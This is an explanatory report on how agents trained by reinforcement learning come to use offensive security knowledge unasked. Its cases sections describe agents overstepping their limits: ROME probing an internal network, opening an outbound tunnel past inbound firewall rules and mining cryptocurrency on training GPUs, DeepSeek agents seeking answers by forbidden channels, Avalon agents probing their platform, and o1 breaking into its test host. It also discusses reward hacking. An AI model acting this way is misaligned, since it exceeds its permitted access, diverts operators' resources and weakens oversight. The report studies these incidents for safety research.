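# Offensive security knowledge in AI agents trained by reinforcement learning for other tasks

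## How agents are trained and where their security knowledge comes from

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools such as a command line, a browser or a code editor. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Some agents rewarded for fixing software and similar work have done things an intruder would do, such as probing a network, without being asked.

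An agent that behaves this way is using offensive security knowledge, which is knowledge that can be used to gain unauthorized access to computer systems. Administrators and defenders also need much of this knowledge. Surfacing occurs when an agent uses it without being asked while pursuing a different task. Most of the knowledge appears to come from ordinary text and code, which the model is trained on long before it is given software bugs to fix.

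### The stages of training

ROME, an open model from engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because *Let It Flow* (2025) describes its training in detail and reports unauthorized network activity during that training. The table lists the training stages in order. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (as the general model Qwen3) | Web pages, documents, books and code in 119 languages | about 36 trillion tokens |
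| Continued pretraining, first part | Software tasks built from real code projects, plus some general reasoning text | about 500 billion tokens |
| Continued pretraining, second part | Recordings of stronger models at work with tools | about 300 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations: 70% agent tasks, 15% reasoning, 15% general instructions | on the order of a million examples |
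| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with automatic tests | about 2,000 tasks |

In pretraining, a model learns only to predict the next token across a very large corpus, but doing this well requires a great deal of knowledge about whatever the text describes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining on about 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion tokens from a mixture richer in science, mathematics and code, and finally a smaller set of long documents.

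Continued pretraining keeps the same objective as pretraining but uses different data. ROME's developers took about one million projects from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and paired bug reports with the changes that resolved them. They used these pairs to build exercises in which the model had to find the faulty files, fix them, or write a test for the fix. In the second part of continued pretraining, the model trained on recordings of stronger models working in file systems and simulated shops, including runs that went wrong and recovered.

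Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate chosen demonstrations. The developers excluded from the learning signal any step that had led to a tool error, so the model would not learn the mistake along with the rest of the demonstration.

The demonstrations and RL tasks needed environments in which an agent could run programs. Besides GitHub material, the developers collected terminal sessions from developer forums, which are records of the commands people typed and the results they got. They sorted these sessions by type of task, such as debugging, data science and system administration. The full programming collection contained 76,000 tasks and recordings, or about 30 billion tokens. So ROME's training included practice at system administration as well as text about it.

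This route is common. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, write that frontier models now include a stage called midtraining between pretraining and later training. By their account, midtraining used trillions of tokens for the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next and about 1.55 trillion for GLM-5. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on automatically checkable coding tasks through midtraining and then RL, much as with ROME. In their own experiments at NVIDIA, Singhal and colleagues found that recordings of agents were only a tenth of the midtraining mixture but accounted for most of the improvement in the finished agent, which means that much of the way an agent works is in place before RL begins.

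### Episodes, rewards and sandboxes

RL training is divided into episodes, each of which is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The agent issues a command, the environment returns the output, and this repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of turns. In earlier RL for chatbots, an episode ended after a single scored reply (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). Agents are instead scored on a chain of actions, some of which change files or send requests to other machines.

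For coding tasks, a program usually computes the score. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), for example, a script tests the agent's work and returns pass or fail as the reward. With this training, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the same size as ROME, improved from about 32% to 42% on a benchmark of software faults in several programming languages.

ROME's developers also paid out a reward only when every test passed. They began with about 60,000 candidate tasks, estimated the difficulty of each from how often existing models solved it, and kept roughly 2,000 of middling difficulty. The tests themselves stayed out of the agent's environment until it had finished. The starting point for the learning rule was a standard method called REINFORCE:

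∇J = E[ R(τ) ∇log π(τ) ]

Here τ is the whole episode, R(τ) is its reward, and π(τ) is the probability the model gave to the actions it took. E is an average over episodes, and ∇J is the direction in which to adjust the model. Training therefore makes every action in a rewarded episode more likely, in proportion to the reward, whether or not that action helped.

The developers refined this by dividing an episode into chunks, each typically ending in a tool call, and giving later chunks more credit. A chunk's weight is γ^Δ × R, where R is the final reward, Δ is the number of chunks between it and the end, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ were 0.99, a tool call 50 chunks before the end would get about 60% of the weight of the last one. The formula accounts for timing but still has no term for whether an action was necessary or permitted.

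On some tasks the agent never succeeded, so RL had nothing to reinforce. For these tasks, the developers replayed the opening of a successful run and let the agent finish from there, then moved the starting point earlier step by step as the agent improved.

All this happens in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. ROME's training system gives each task its own sandbox with its own rules for network access, so that a crash or a deleted file affects only that sandbox. Some researchers restrict agents much further. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of frontier coding models, the agents could read and analyse code from three large projects but not modify it, and the machine had only a minimal set of software packages.

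That investigation concerned reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. If a test checks too little, a program can pass and earn the reward without doing its job. *Let It Flow* warns that faulty tests can teach an agent to exploit weaknesses in the evaluation instead of solving the problem, and describes several rounds of filtering to catch such cases. Singhal and colleagues likewise removed recordings in which an agent had found the finished solution in a project's history or on the internet.

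Reward hacking and surfacing can overlap, but either can occur without the other. An agent can hack its reward by copying a published answer, which requires no security knowledge. It may also probe a network without gaining any reward for it.

### Security knowledge in ordinary data

A training corpus can contain security knowledge even if nobody deliberately adds material on hacking. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text from 30 sources chosen for their open licences. The text includes questions and answers from the StackExchange sites, discussions of faults on GitHub, and logs since 2004 from the public chat channels of Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. People have long used these sites and channels to get help with accounts, permissions and network settings.

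Code contains the same knowledge in working form. The training data described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) includes some 528 million files. About 10 million are shell scripts, which list commands an administrator would otherwise type by hand, and nearly two million specify how to build the kind of isolated software environment agents often work in.

Other public writing deals with security directly. *HackerSignal* (2026) gathered 7.45 million documents from 64 forums and other sources, including official vulnerability notices, bug bounty reports, and the code changes that fixed the flaws. Such fixes are made in ordinary software projects, so a corpus built from a million GitHub projects and their repairs, like ROME's, almost certainly contains some.

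Another source is capture-the-flag competitions, in which people solve security puzzles or break into practice systems. Participants often publish write-ups of their solutions. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) collected 6,188 of these write-ups from 543 competitions held between 2017 and 2025. They may be especially useful to a model learning to act, since many record the whole attempt, including the first look around, the commands tried, the errors, and what finally worked.

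Much of this material is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate and illegitimate purposes. For example, an administrator can log in to a remote server to restart a program that has stopped, and an intruder with a stolen password can log in to the same server with the same software. Both could have learned how to do this from the same manual page. The difference is that the administrator has permission, and a manual cannot specify whether a particular person is allowed to use a particular machine.

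Material written for defenders also contains offensive knowledge. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) trained a security model using four kinds of public sources: records of vulnerabilities and threats, reference catalogues, working materials, and defensive guidance with platform documentation. The working materials include both rules for detecting attacks and scripts that imitate attacks, because defenders need something to test the rules against. A developer who wanted to filter offensive text out of a corpus would have to decide what to do with both.

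### How much security text there is

*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available indication of how much web text is about cybersecurity. To find training text for a security assistant, the researchers searched FineWeb, a public collection of about 17.2 trillion tokens of cleaned web pages from 2013 to 2024. A classifier trained to recognize writing on cybersecurity picked out about 125 million documents, containing 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.52% of the collection. (The paper also gives 0.77% in one place, which does not fit its totals.) The share grew over the period.

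The estimate that half a percent of FineWeb is security text is rough, and it includes defensive as well as offensive material, because the classifier was trained on forum categories, tags and keywords for the whole subject. The classifier did well on a labelled validation set, but security text is much rarer on the open web than in that set, so false positives make up a larger share of what it flags. The total also counts some pages several times, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl of the web. Even so, 89.8 billion tokens is a lot of text. Qwen3's corpus is not public, so any figure for it is a guess, but at the same 0.52%, its 36 trillion tokens would include nearly 190 billion tokens of security text.

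Suryanto and colleagues also report a corpus of 46.8 billion tokens, which includes both security text and general text. To keep their model from forgetting other subjects, they mixed in educational web pages equal to 30% of the security text, which would be about 27 billion tokens, and then removed near-duplicates from the mixture. They do not report how much of each remained in the 46.8 billion tokens. If both kinds of text shrank by the same proportion, about 36 billion tokens would be security text. If the educational pages lost nothing, only about 20 billion would be. They trained the model on the most recent quarter of the mixture, 11.7 billion tokens.

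Fine-tuning data adds comparatively little. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) estimated that security-related prompts made up between 0.2% and 1.8% of each of eight widely used general fine-tuning datasets. The largest count in any of them was about 13,000 prompts, compared with 125 million web documents. Although the researchers were building a security model, they chose not to teach it new security facts during fine-tuning, citing earlier work suggesting that doing so makes a model more likely to state falsehoods. They relied mainly on pretraining for that knowledge.

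There is fairly clear evidence that a general model retains security knowledge from this reading. Suryanto and colleagues put 30,000 multiple-choice questions to several models. The smaller general model Qwen3-8B-Base, with no added security training, answered 84% of the questions correctly overall and 88% of those on offensive skills. Further pretraining on the security corpus raised the overall score by about one point. Each question had four options, so guessing would yield 25%, and picking the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out an intrusion.

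Specialized training can still help. On a set of older security benchmarks, the same further pretraining added nearly four points, and it raised the score from 64% to 78% on one where the model matches a vulnerability to its underlying type of weakness. Ovadia and colleagues gained 13 points on average with a model of the same size by combining midtraining and fine-tuning. General pretraining seems to supply broad working knowledge of the field but leave gaps in knowledge of its specialized classifications.

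## Cases from training runs in which nobody asked for hacking

A model can know a lot about security and never use it on a job that doesn't call for it. The evidence that some agents do use it unasked comes mostly from developers' descriptions of their own training runs. These tend to be short, and they cover quite different kinds of behaviour, from cheating on a test to crashing a machine by accident. It therefore helps to define surfacing more strictly. An act counts as surfacing if it passes four tests:

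1. Nobody requested it.
2. The intended way of doing the task did not need it.
3. It belongs to the repertoire of an administrator or an intruder, like probing a network or gaining administrator rights.
4. The RL tasks did not themselves teach it.

The test about requests excludes security work that an agent was asked to do, such as attacking a company's network at the company's request and reporting the weaknesses. The test about need excludes work that involves security only because the task requires it. For example, an agent told to repair a mail server may have to change who can read certain files. The test about repertoire excludes reward hacks that require no security knowledge.

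Surfacing means that an agent's security knowledge came from earlier training and that rewards for unrelated work were enough to bring it into use. The test about teaching therefore excludes cases where RL taught the behavior. For example, if developers reward an agent for scanning networks in a security exercise and it later scans a network while fixing a spreadsheet program, RL has taught a habit that spread to a task where nobody wanted it. Applying the test requires a list of the RL tasks, which developers rarely publish in full.

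None of the four tests depends on harm or intent. An agent that scans a network because a download failed can pass all four, even if it finds nothing and gives up.

### The ROME incident

The fullest account of a possible case is a few paragraphs about ROME in *Let It Flow*. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the developers' training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network. Others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation.

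At first the developers treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in from outside or a mistake in the rules on outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The developers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent issuing the tool calls that led to the traffic.

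In the most striking instance, the agent opened and used a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts as an outgoing connection but then lets the outside computer reach back in, so rules that screen only incoming traffic do not catch it. The developers also saw the agent mining cryptocurrency on graphics processors (GPUs) meant for training, which diverted computing power from the training run and raised its cost. According to the developers, the task prompts did not ask for any of this, and the agent did not need it to complete its tasks within the sandbox.

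The tunnel worked, and the mining used real computing power. The developers also mention attempts to probe the internal network, but do not state that the agent reached anything there. They do not identify the machine at the other end of the tunnel or the account that would have received the mining proceeds, either of which would help show whether an outsider was involved.

It is also unclear how the traffic reached the company's firewall. A separate program was supposed to enforce each sandbox's network rules. The developers write that the behaviour fell outside the intended sandbox, but do not say whether the rules failed, were too loose or were missing for those episodes. If outgoing connections were open, the agent did not have to break through anything, and the incident is evidence of less skill than the word "escape" suggests.

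The developers responded mainly with new training data. They sorted the problems in their logs into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set limits, and failures to be open about what the agent was doing. They then built tasks with hazards hidden in the prompt, the agent's tools or the code it was working on. In one example, an agent editing code is nudged towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The developers used demonstrations of safe behaviour on such tasks in later fine-tuning and RL. Axios, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), also reported tighter restrictions on the model. The developers' account of the incident includes neither these restrictions nor any measurement of whether the behaviour became rarer afterwards.

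### What the account leaves out

The developers write that they gathered the logs from their whole dataset and analysed the problems statistically, but their account includes no figures. ROME's training used more than a million recorded episodes, so it matters whether the alerts came from a few episodes or thousands.

The account also includes no transcripts of the agent's commands or of any reasoning it wrote before acting, and it does not describe the agent's tasks. It omits whether the episodes with unauthorized activity earned a reward. This matters because an agent that mined cryptocurrency and then earned a reward for fixing a bug would have become more likely to do both.

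It is also unclear which model acted. The developers attribute the behaviour to RL and mention RL records among their evidence, which points to ROME or an earlier version of it. But the account appears in the part of the paper about preparing data, and begins with the developers running agents on tasks to record what they did. Much of that recording used other models, including Anthropic's Claude and Qwen3-Coder-480B, an Alibaba model 16 times the size of ROME. The safe demonstrations the developers made in response went into "subsequent" fine-tuning and RL, which would put the incident before at least some of ROME's RL.

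These details are consistent if the incident happened in an early round of RL and the developers used what they learned to build data for the final version. This is a guess, but the references to RL are explicit, repeated, and hard to explain if a borrowed model was only recording demonstrations. If Claude or the larger Qwen model was acting instead, ROME's training tasks don't explain where the behaviour came from, and the relevant RL is whatever that other model went through.

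### Claims about a motive

The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the paper first appeared in December 2025 and that the developers revised it in January. Most of the news coverage came in March 2026, and some of it attributed a motive to the agent. The Cryptonomist (2026) wrote that the agent appeared to have concluded that more computing power and money would help it complete its objectives. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, gave the same explanation.

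Nothing in the developers' account of the incident supports this. The developers call the acts "instrumental side effects" of tool use under RL. The phrase may mean only that the acts were by-products of an agent trying things with its tools. It may also refer to instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful means, such as money and computing power. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the incident to that hypothesis.

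The money explanation also has problems. Mining uses computing power, so an agent short of it would have even less. Money would help only if the agent had something to buy and a way to pay, and it is hard to see what it could buy during a coding task with automatic tests. A model can act on a bad plan, but without transcripts there is no evidence that this one had any plan involving money.

A less dramatic possibility is that the training data leaned towards cryptocurrency in some way, as a columnist for The Age suggested in a piece carried by QOSHE as *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026). Mining software also comes up a lot in writing about server security, because intruders often install it on machines they have taken over. A model trained on a lot of this writing could plausibly produce the same sequence of actions even if it had no use for the proceeds.

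### Doubts about whether the agent was responsible

Some readers of the paper suspected that a person was behind the mining, either an outsider who had broken into the servers or an employee using the company's GPUs for private profit. The match between alerts and episodes is fairly good evidence against both. A separately installed mining program would normally run regardless of what the agent was doing, and it would not leave tool calls in the model's logs.

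The logs are weaker evidence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page and an agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent would issue the tool calls itself in that case too. ROME's programming tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code projects, any of which might have contained such instructions. The heise online article *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reported that the researchers had ruled out prompt injection. In their own account of the incident, the researchers state only that the task prompts did not ask for the behaviour, which does not rule out instructions in other text the agent read. The developers knew about this danger, since they planted such instructions in the test tasks they built afterwards, so they probably looked for it.

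An employee of Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran the paper through a detector, which classified most of it as human-written but the account of the incident as AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and the developers may only have had a model polish that passage. Even if the result is right, it does not cast doubt on whether the firewall alerts happened, but it is a good reason not to rely too heavily on exact phrases such as "instrumental side effects".

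The developers seem unlikely to have invented the story outright, since it reflects badly on their own security and they put it in the middle of a long technical paper, where few people noticed it for two months or more. But they did little to help anyone check it. Axios and the columnist for The Age both asked for comment and reported no reply.

In March 2026, a statement that circulated on X as a follow-up from Alibaba gave a different explanation for the mining. It said that the model's task was a security audit, in which it had to investigate abnormal processor use on a server, and that the model, without being asked, simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. If this account is right, the task was already about security, and it is very hard to argue that the agent wanted money.

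The statement is consistent with the developers' claim that no prompt requested mining. It is harder to reconcile with their complaint that the mining diverted GPUs from training at real cost, since a simulation would not need to do that. As readers quoted it, the statement explains the mining but not the tunnel or the network probing.

The evidence makes it likely that an agent did these things without being prompted to. It is much less clear whether RL had taught it to do them. ROME's training material included system administration, and administrators open tunnels and check which machines on a network respond. Exercises in system administration could therefore have rewarded the same acts for legitimate reasons. A typical exercise would be to investigate abnormal processor use, as in the statement on X. It is unknown how many of the final RL tasks were of this type.

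### Reports from other developers

OpenAI, DeepSeek and General Reasoning have also described agents misbehaving in training or evaluation in 2026. In September, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents on DeepSeek's sandbox platform had looked for answers through channels they were not supposed to use and had sometimes damaged the environments they ran in.

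This is difficult to use as evidence of surfacing. The platform serves both training and evaluation, and the report does not separate the two. Its workload includes security tasks, in which an attack may be what the developers want. Some of the damage came from ordinary commands and mistakes, which would fail the test about repertoire. The search for answers is more relevant because it was reward hacking and some of it drew on an intruder's skills. But Huang and colleagues give no rates, and a single unit of the platform handles about three million sandboxes a day, so the episodes they describe could be very rare.

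General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model, to work in teams of up to nine agents that share one reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, November 2026) reported that some of these agents had probed the platform they were running on instead of working on the task. The researchers saw this in 25 of the 147 training environments and found no case in which an agent obtained login credentials.

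One of the 25 environments was a capture-the-flag environment, where the probing appeared in 23 of 146 sessions (about 16%). Zarov and colleagues do not give a rate for the others. The spread across environments suggests that the behaviour did not depend on the task being about security. However, the same model played every role in every environment, and at least one environment rewarded it for breaking into things. The model could have learned the behaviour there and carried it into the other environments. The test about teaching is meant to rule this out.

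### A hard case from a security challenge

In September 2024, OpenAI described an earlier, similar episode in the system card, or safety report, for its model o1, though it happened in an evaluation rather than a training run. The model was given a capture-the-flag challenge, but the target machine had failed to start. The model probed the network, gained access to the system that hosted the test and obtained the answer from there. OpenAI considered this benign and close to ordinary troubleshooting, but noted that the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible.

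The episode is hard to classify. The model had been asked to hack only the target, and nobody had invited it to use the host. But the target was down, so the model had no legitimate way to succeed. This made it a blocked task, meaning one that an agent cannot complete by the intended route. If this was surfacing, it was a weak instance, because the challenge already required security knowledge and the model applied it to something other than the target.

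The table compares the cases with the four tests.

| Case | Not requested | Not needed for the intended route | Administrator's or intruder's repertoire | Not taught by the RL tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, network probing | Yes | Yes, according to the developers | Yes | Unclear; the training data included system administration |
| ROME, outbound tunnel | Yes | Yes, according to the developers | Yes | Unclear, for the same reason |
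| ROME, mining | Yes, but the task may have been a security audit | Yes, according to the developers | Yes, when done on someone else's machine without permission | Unclear, for the same reason |
| DeepSeek's agents | Mixed; some tasks asked for attacks | Yes, where agents sought answers by unintended channels | Some of the acts | Doubtful; the workload included security tasks |
| Avalon-M1-Mini | Yes, as regards the platform | Yes | Yes | Doubtful; RL included a capture-the-flag environment |
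| o1 | Partly; the task asked for hacking, but not of the host | Yes, but the intended route was blocked | Yes | Unknown |

ROME's tunnel is probably the best candidate for offensive behaviour taught by RL. To settle whether RL taught it, the developers would have to publish the RL tasks and run the pre-RL model on the same episodes. If that model opened tunnels about as often, the behaviour came from pretraining or from imitating demonstrations, and RL mostly gave the model more opportunities to do it. If the pre-RL model never opened tunnels, RL played a larger part, either by teaching the skill or by making the model more likely to use a skill it already had.

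## Whether reinforcement learning teaches skills or brings out existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL mostly makes a language model more likely to produce behaviour it was already capable of, or teaches it behaviour it could not produce before.

Elicitation means making a model reliably show an ability it already has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) contrasts it with capability creation, which brings new behaviour within a model's reach. The line is hard to draw because a language model gives every possible string of text some probability above zero, so strictly speaking nothing is out of reach. Li and Liu therefore count a behaviour as accessible only if the model can produce it in a limited number of attempts. For example, training elicits a behaviour if it makes it common when it previously appeared once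 in a thousand attempts. Creation applies to behaviours that the model may never produce in any realistic number of attempts before training, such as those that depend on a long series of unlikely steps.

Elicitation can still look dramatic. Many RL methods penalize the model for drifting away from its starting point, and under this penalty the ideal result of training is:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

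Here p(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, R(y) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and q(y) is the probability after training. Suppose the starting model gives one response 10,000 times less often than another. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the rare response becomes more likely than the common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds 9.2. If the rare response succeeds and earns 1, while the common one fails and earns 0, this happens for any β below about 0.11. To a user, the model would seem to have suddenly gained an ability, although training had only made an existing behavior more frequent.

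### Counting attempts

The standard measure in this debate is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a behaviour with p = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A single attempt almost never shows it, and 100 attempts show it about 1% of the time. But 10,000 attempts show it at least once with probability 63%. (The figure is not 100% because some batches of 10,000 contain the behaviour two or three times and others not at all.)

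Researchers do not know p, so they make n attempts, where n is larger than k, and count the successes, c. Their estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, or 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in 64 attempts, the estimate of pass@8 is 12.5%. They then average the estimates over all problems in a test.

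Coverage is the probability that a pretrained model already assigns to successful courses of action. It matters because RL can only reinforce what the model does in some episode. Researchers usually estimate coverage from pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, at a large k. This measure can also help distinguish whether RL teaches skills or brings out existing ones. With one attempt per task, the trained model should solve more tasks than the base model (the model before RL) in either case. With hundreds of attempts, the base model should catch up if RL only brings out existing skills, but the trained model should stay ahead if RL teaches new ones.

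The same arithmetic applies to unwanted behaviour. *SimHack* (2026), a study of reward hacking in coding RL, reports that hacking can start earlier when the model makes more attempts at each problem. A rare hack then has more chances to occur and be rewarded.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) brings out existing skills. It compares base models with RL-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, with RL applied directly after pretraining.

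The RL-trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. RL had apparently made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but unable to solve a few others. In one run, success on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

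Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved, to check whether it had guessed the answers over hundreds of attempts. For 24 of 25 problems from a school mathematics set, at least one solution had correct reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, and guessing is also an unlikely explanation for them because a program has to pass every test.

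By contrast, training on a stronger model's output raised the smaller model's results at every number of attempts, so the smaller model seems to have gained new solutions. ROME's developers trained it on recordings of stronger models before RL began. If ROME could do something its base model could not, those recordings are at least as likely a source as RL.

The pattern extends to plain facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions immediately, without written reasoning. They removed test questions about any fact in the training set. RL still raised accuracy by an average of about 27% relative to the starting level. On one set of questions, the Llama model improved from 30% to 46%.

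To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled each model 128 times per question before RL. They then examined the test questions for which the model's most likely answer was wrong. When the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, RL corrected the model's answer about 52% of the time. When it had never appeared, RL still corrected between 6% and 13% of answers. The RL training did not include those facts, so most of the recovered answers had presumably been in the models since pretraining. With 256 attempts, the models without RL nearly matched the RL-trained ones.

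Questions whose answers never appeared in the 128 samples were also the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but a model trained only on them achieved 83% of the gain from the full set, compared with 31% for a model trained only on questions it usually got right. Yang and colleagues found that the missing answers occasionally appeared over the many attempts made during training, and that RL then reinforced them. However, RL made no consistent difference on a very hard set of questions, where the models started at about 4% or 5%.

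### Agents that pull ahead

Yue and colleagues studied models that write one answer and stop. They suggested that results might differ for models that interact with an environment over many turns, and several experiments from 2026 suggest that they do.

*KARL* (2026), from the company Databricks, describes agents that answer questions by searching large collections of documents. One agent went through three rounds of RL on writing biomedical reports, and its score rose from 66 to 85. The trained agent's best score in two attempts beat the base model's best score in 16.

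Researchers trained a second agent on questions that require long searches. They excluded from training every question that the base model had answered correctly in all 16 attempts or in none. After RL, the agent could answer, at least some of the time, 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The researchers take this as direct evidence that RL expanded what the model could do.

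Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that. If the base model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and it might well succeed in the next 16 without any training. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models. The KARL results show a large practical improvement, but they don't cover enough attempts to distinguish between the two views.

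In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions to use a search tool, then tested it on several types of problem with up to 64 attempts at each. One type requires two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. On these questions, the trained and base models performed about equally well with one attempt, but the trained model pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. With 64 attempts, it solved 81 of 100 questions, compared with 77 for the base model.

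This result is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, but the difference is small. After training, the model solved five questions it could not solve before and failed one it had previously solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions solved only 73 test questions. The RL model solved nine that the imitation model could not, and failed only one that the imitation model solved.

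In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for how an agent could outperform its base model. They also found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, on programming, tool use, database queries and a simple grid game. But when they put both models in the same situation and compared the next action, the RL model chose better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of game situations.

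The RL model's advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the previous step, the RL model chose the better next action about two thirds of the time. On programming tasks, it then succeeded in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model. It also did relatively better late in an episode. When the researchers allowed only a few turns, its overall advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

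Zhu and colleagues then measured how likely the base model was to produce what the RL model did on command-line tasks. The base model might well have taken most of the individual actions itself, but it was far less likely than the RL model to produce a whole successful episode, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. For example, a model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 80% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will finish about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, it will finish about once in 13.

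An agent like this has learned no new action, but it completes a task that the base model would fail in any realistic test. This is creation by Li and Liu's definition. The likelihood measurements probably exaggerate the effect, because they apply to the exact text of an episode, including the model's written reasoning, and a base model could do the same thing in different words.

### Conditions for building something new

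Whether RL teaches new skills may depend on what the base model has already learned. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested this with models small enough that the researchers could control all of their training data. Each model had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations to solve. The researchers then trained the models with RL on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

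On problems of the lengths covered in pretraining, RL improved the first attempt but left pass@128 unchanged, much as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL produces real gains when pretraining has not already covered the task heavily and the RL problems are at the edge of what the model can do. In their experiment, the edge was problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved, did not work as well.

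They also varied how much of the pretraining data put the same arithmetic in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When simple problems in that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, RL did not make the model competent there, even though half of the RL problems used the setting. At 1%, RL worked well, including on the longest problems.

The threshold is weak evidence about security knowledge in a large model, because the experiment does not separate the effect of the share of pretraining text from the effect of the amount. An estimated 0.52% of FineWeb is security text, which falls between the two figures. However, 1% of the experiment's pretraining corpus was about 100 million tokens, and FineWeb contains roughly 900 times that much security text.

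Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes between having the parts of a skill and being able to combine them. The task was to transform a string of five digits using two operations, one that rotates the string and one that changes its first digit. Qu taught three small models each operation separately. All three could perform either one almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that combined the two, even with 64 attempts per problem. The table shows the results after RL for two of the models, including versions of one that had already seen some worked examples combining the operations.

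| Model and what it learned before RL | Success on one attempt, before and after RL | Success within 64 attempts, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate operations only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4%, 45.2% | 18.0%, 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, separate operations only | 0%, 47.6% | 0%, 50.0% |

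Qwen3 could already perform both operations, but RL had no complete solutions to reward until the model was given some examples. RL then improved its performance substantially. After 100 examples, RL raised the success rate both on the first attempt and within 64 attempts. After 300, the model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, so RL mostly made it more reliable.

ROME's developers worked around the same obstacle by starting the agent partway through successful runs, which makes its own coverage less of a limit.

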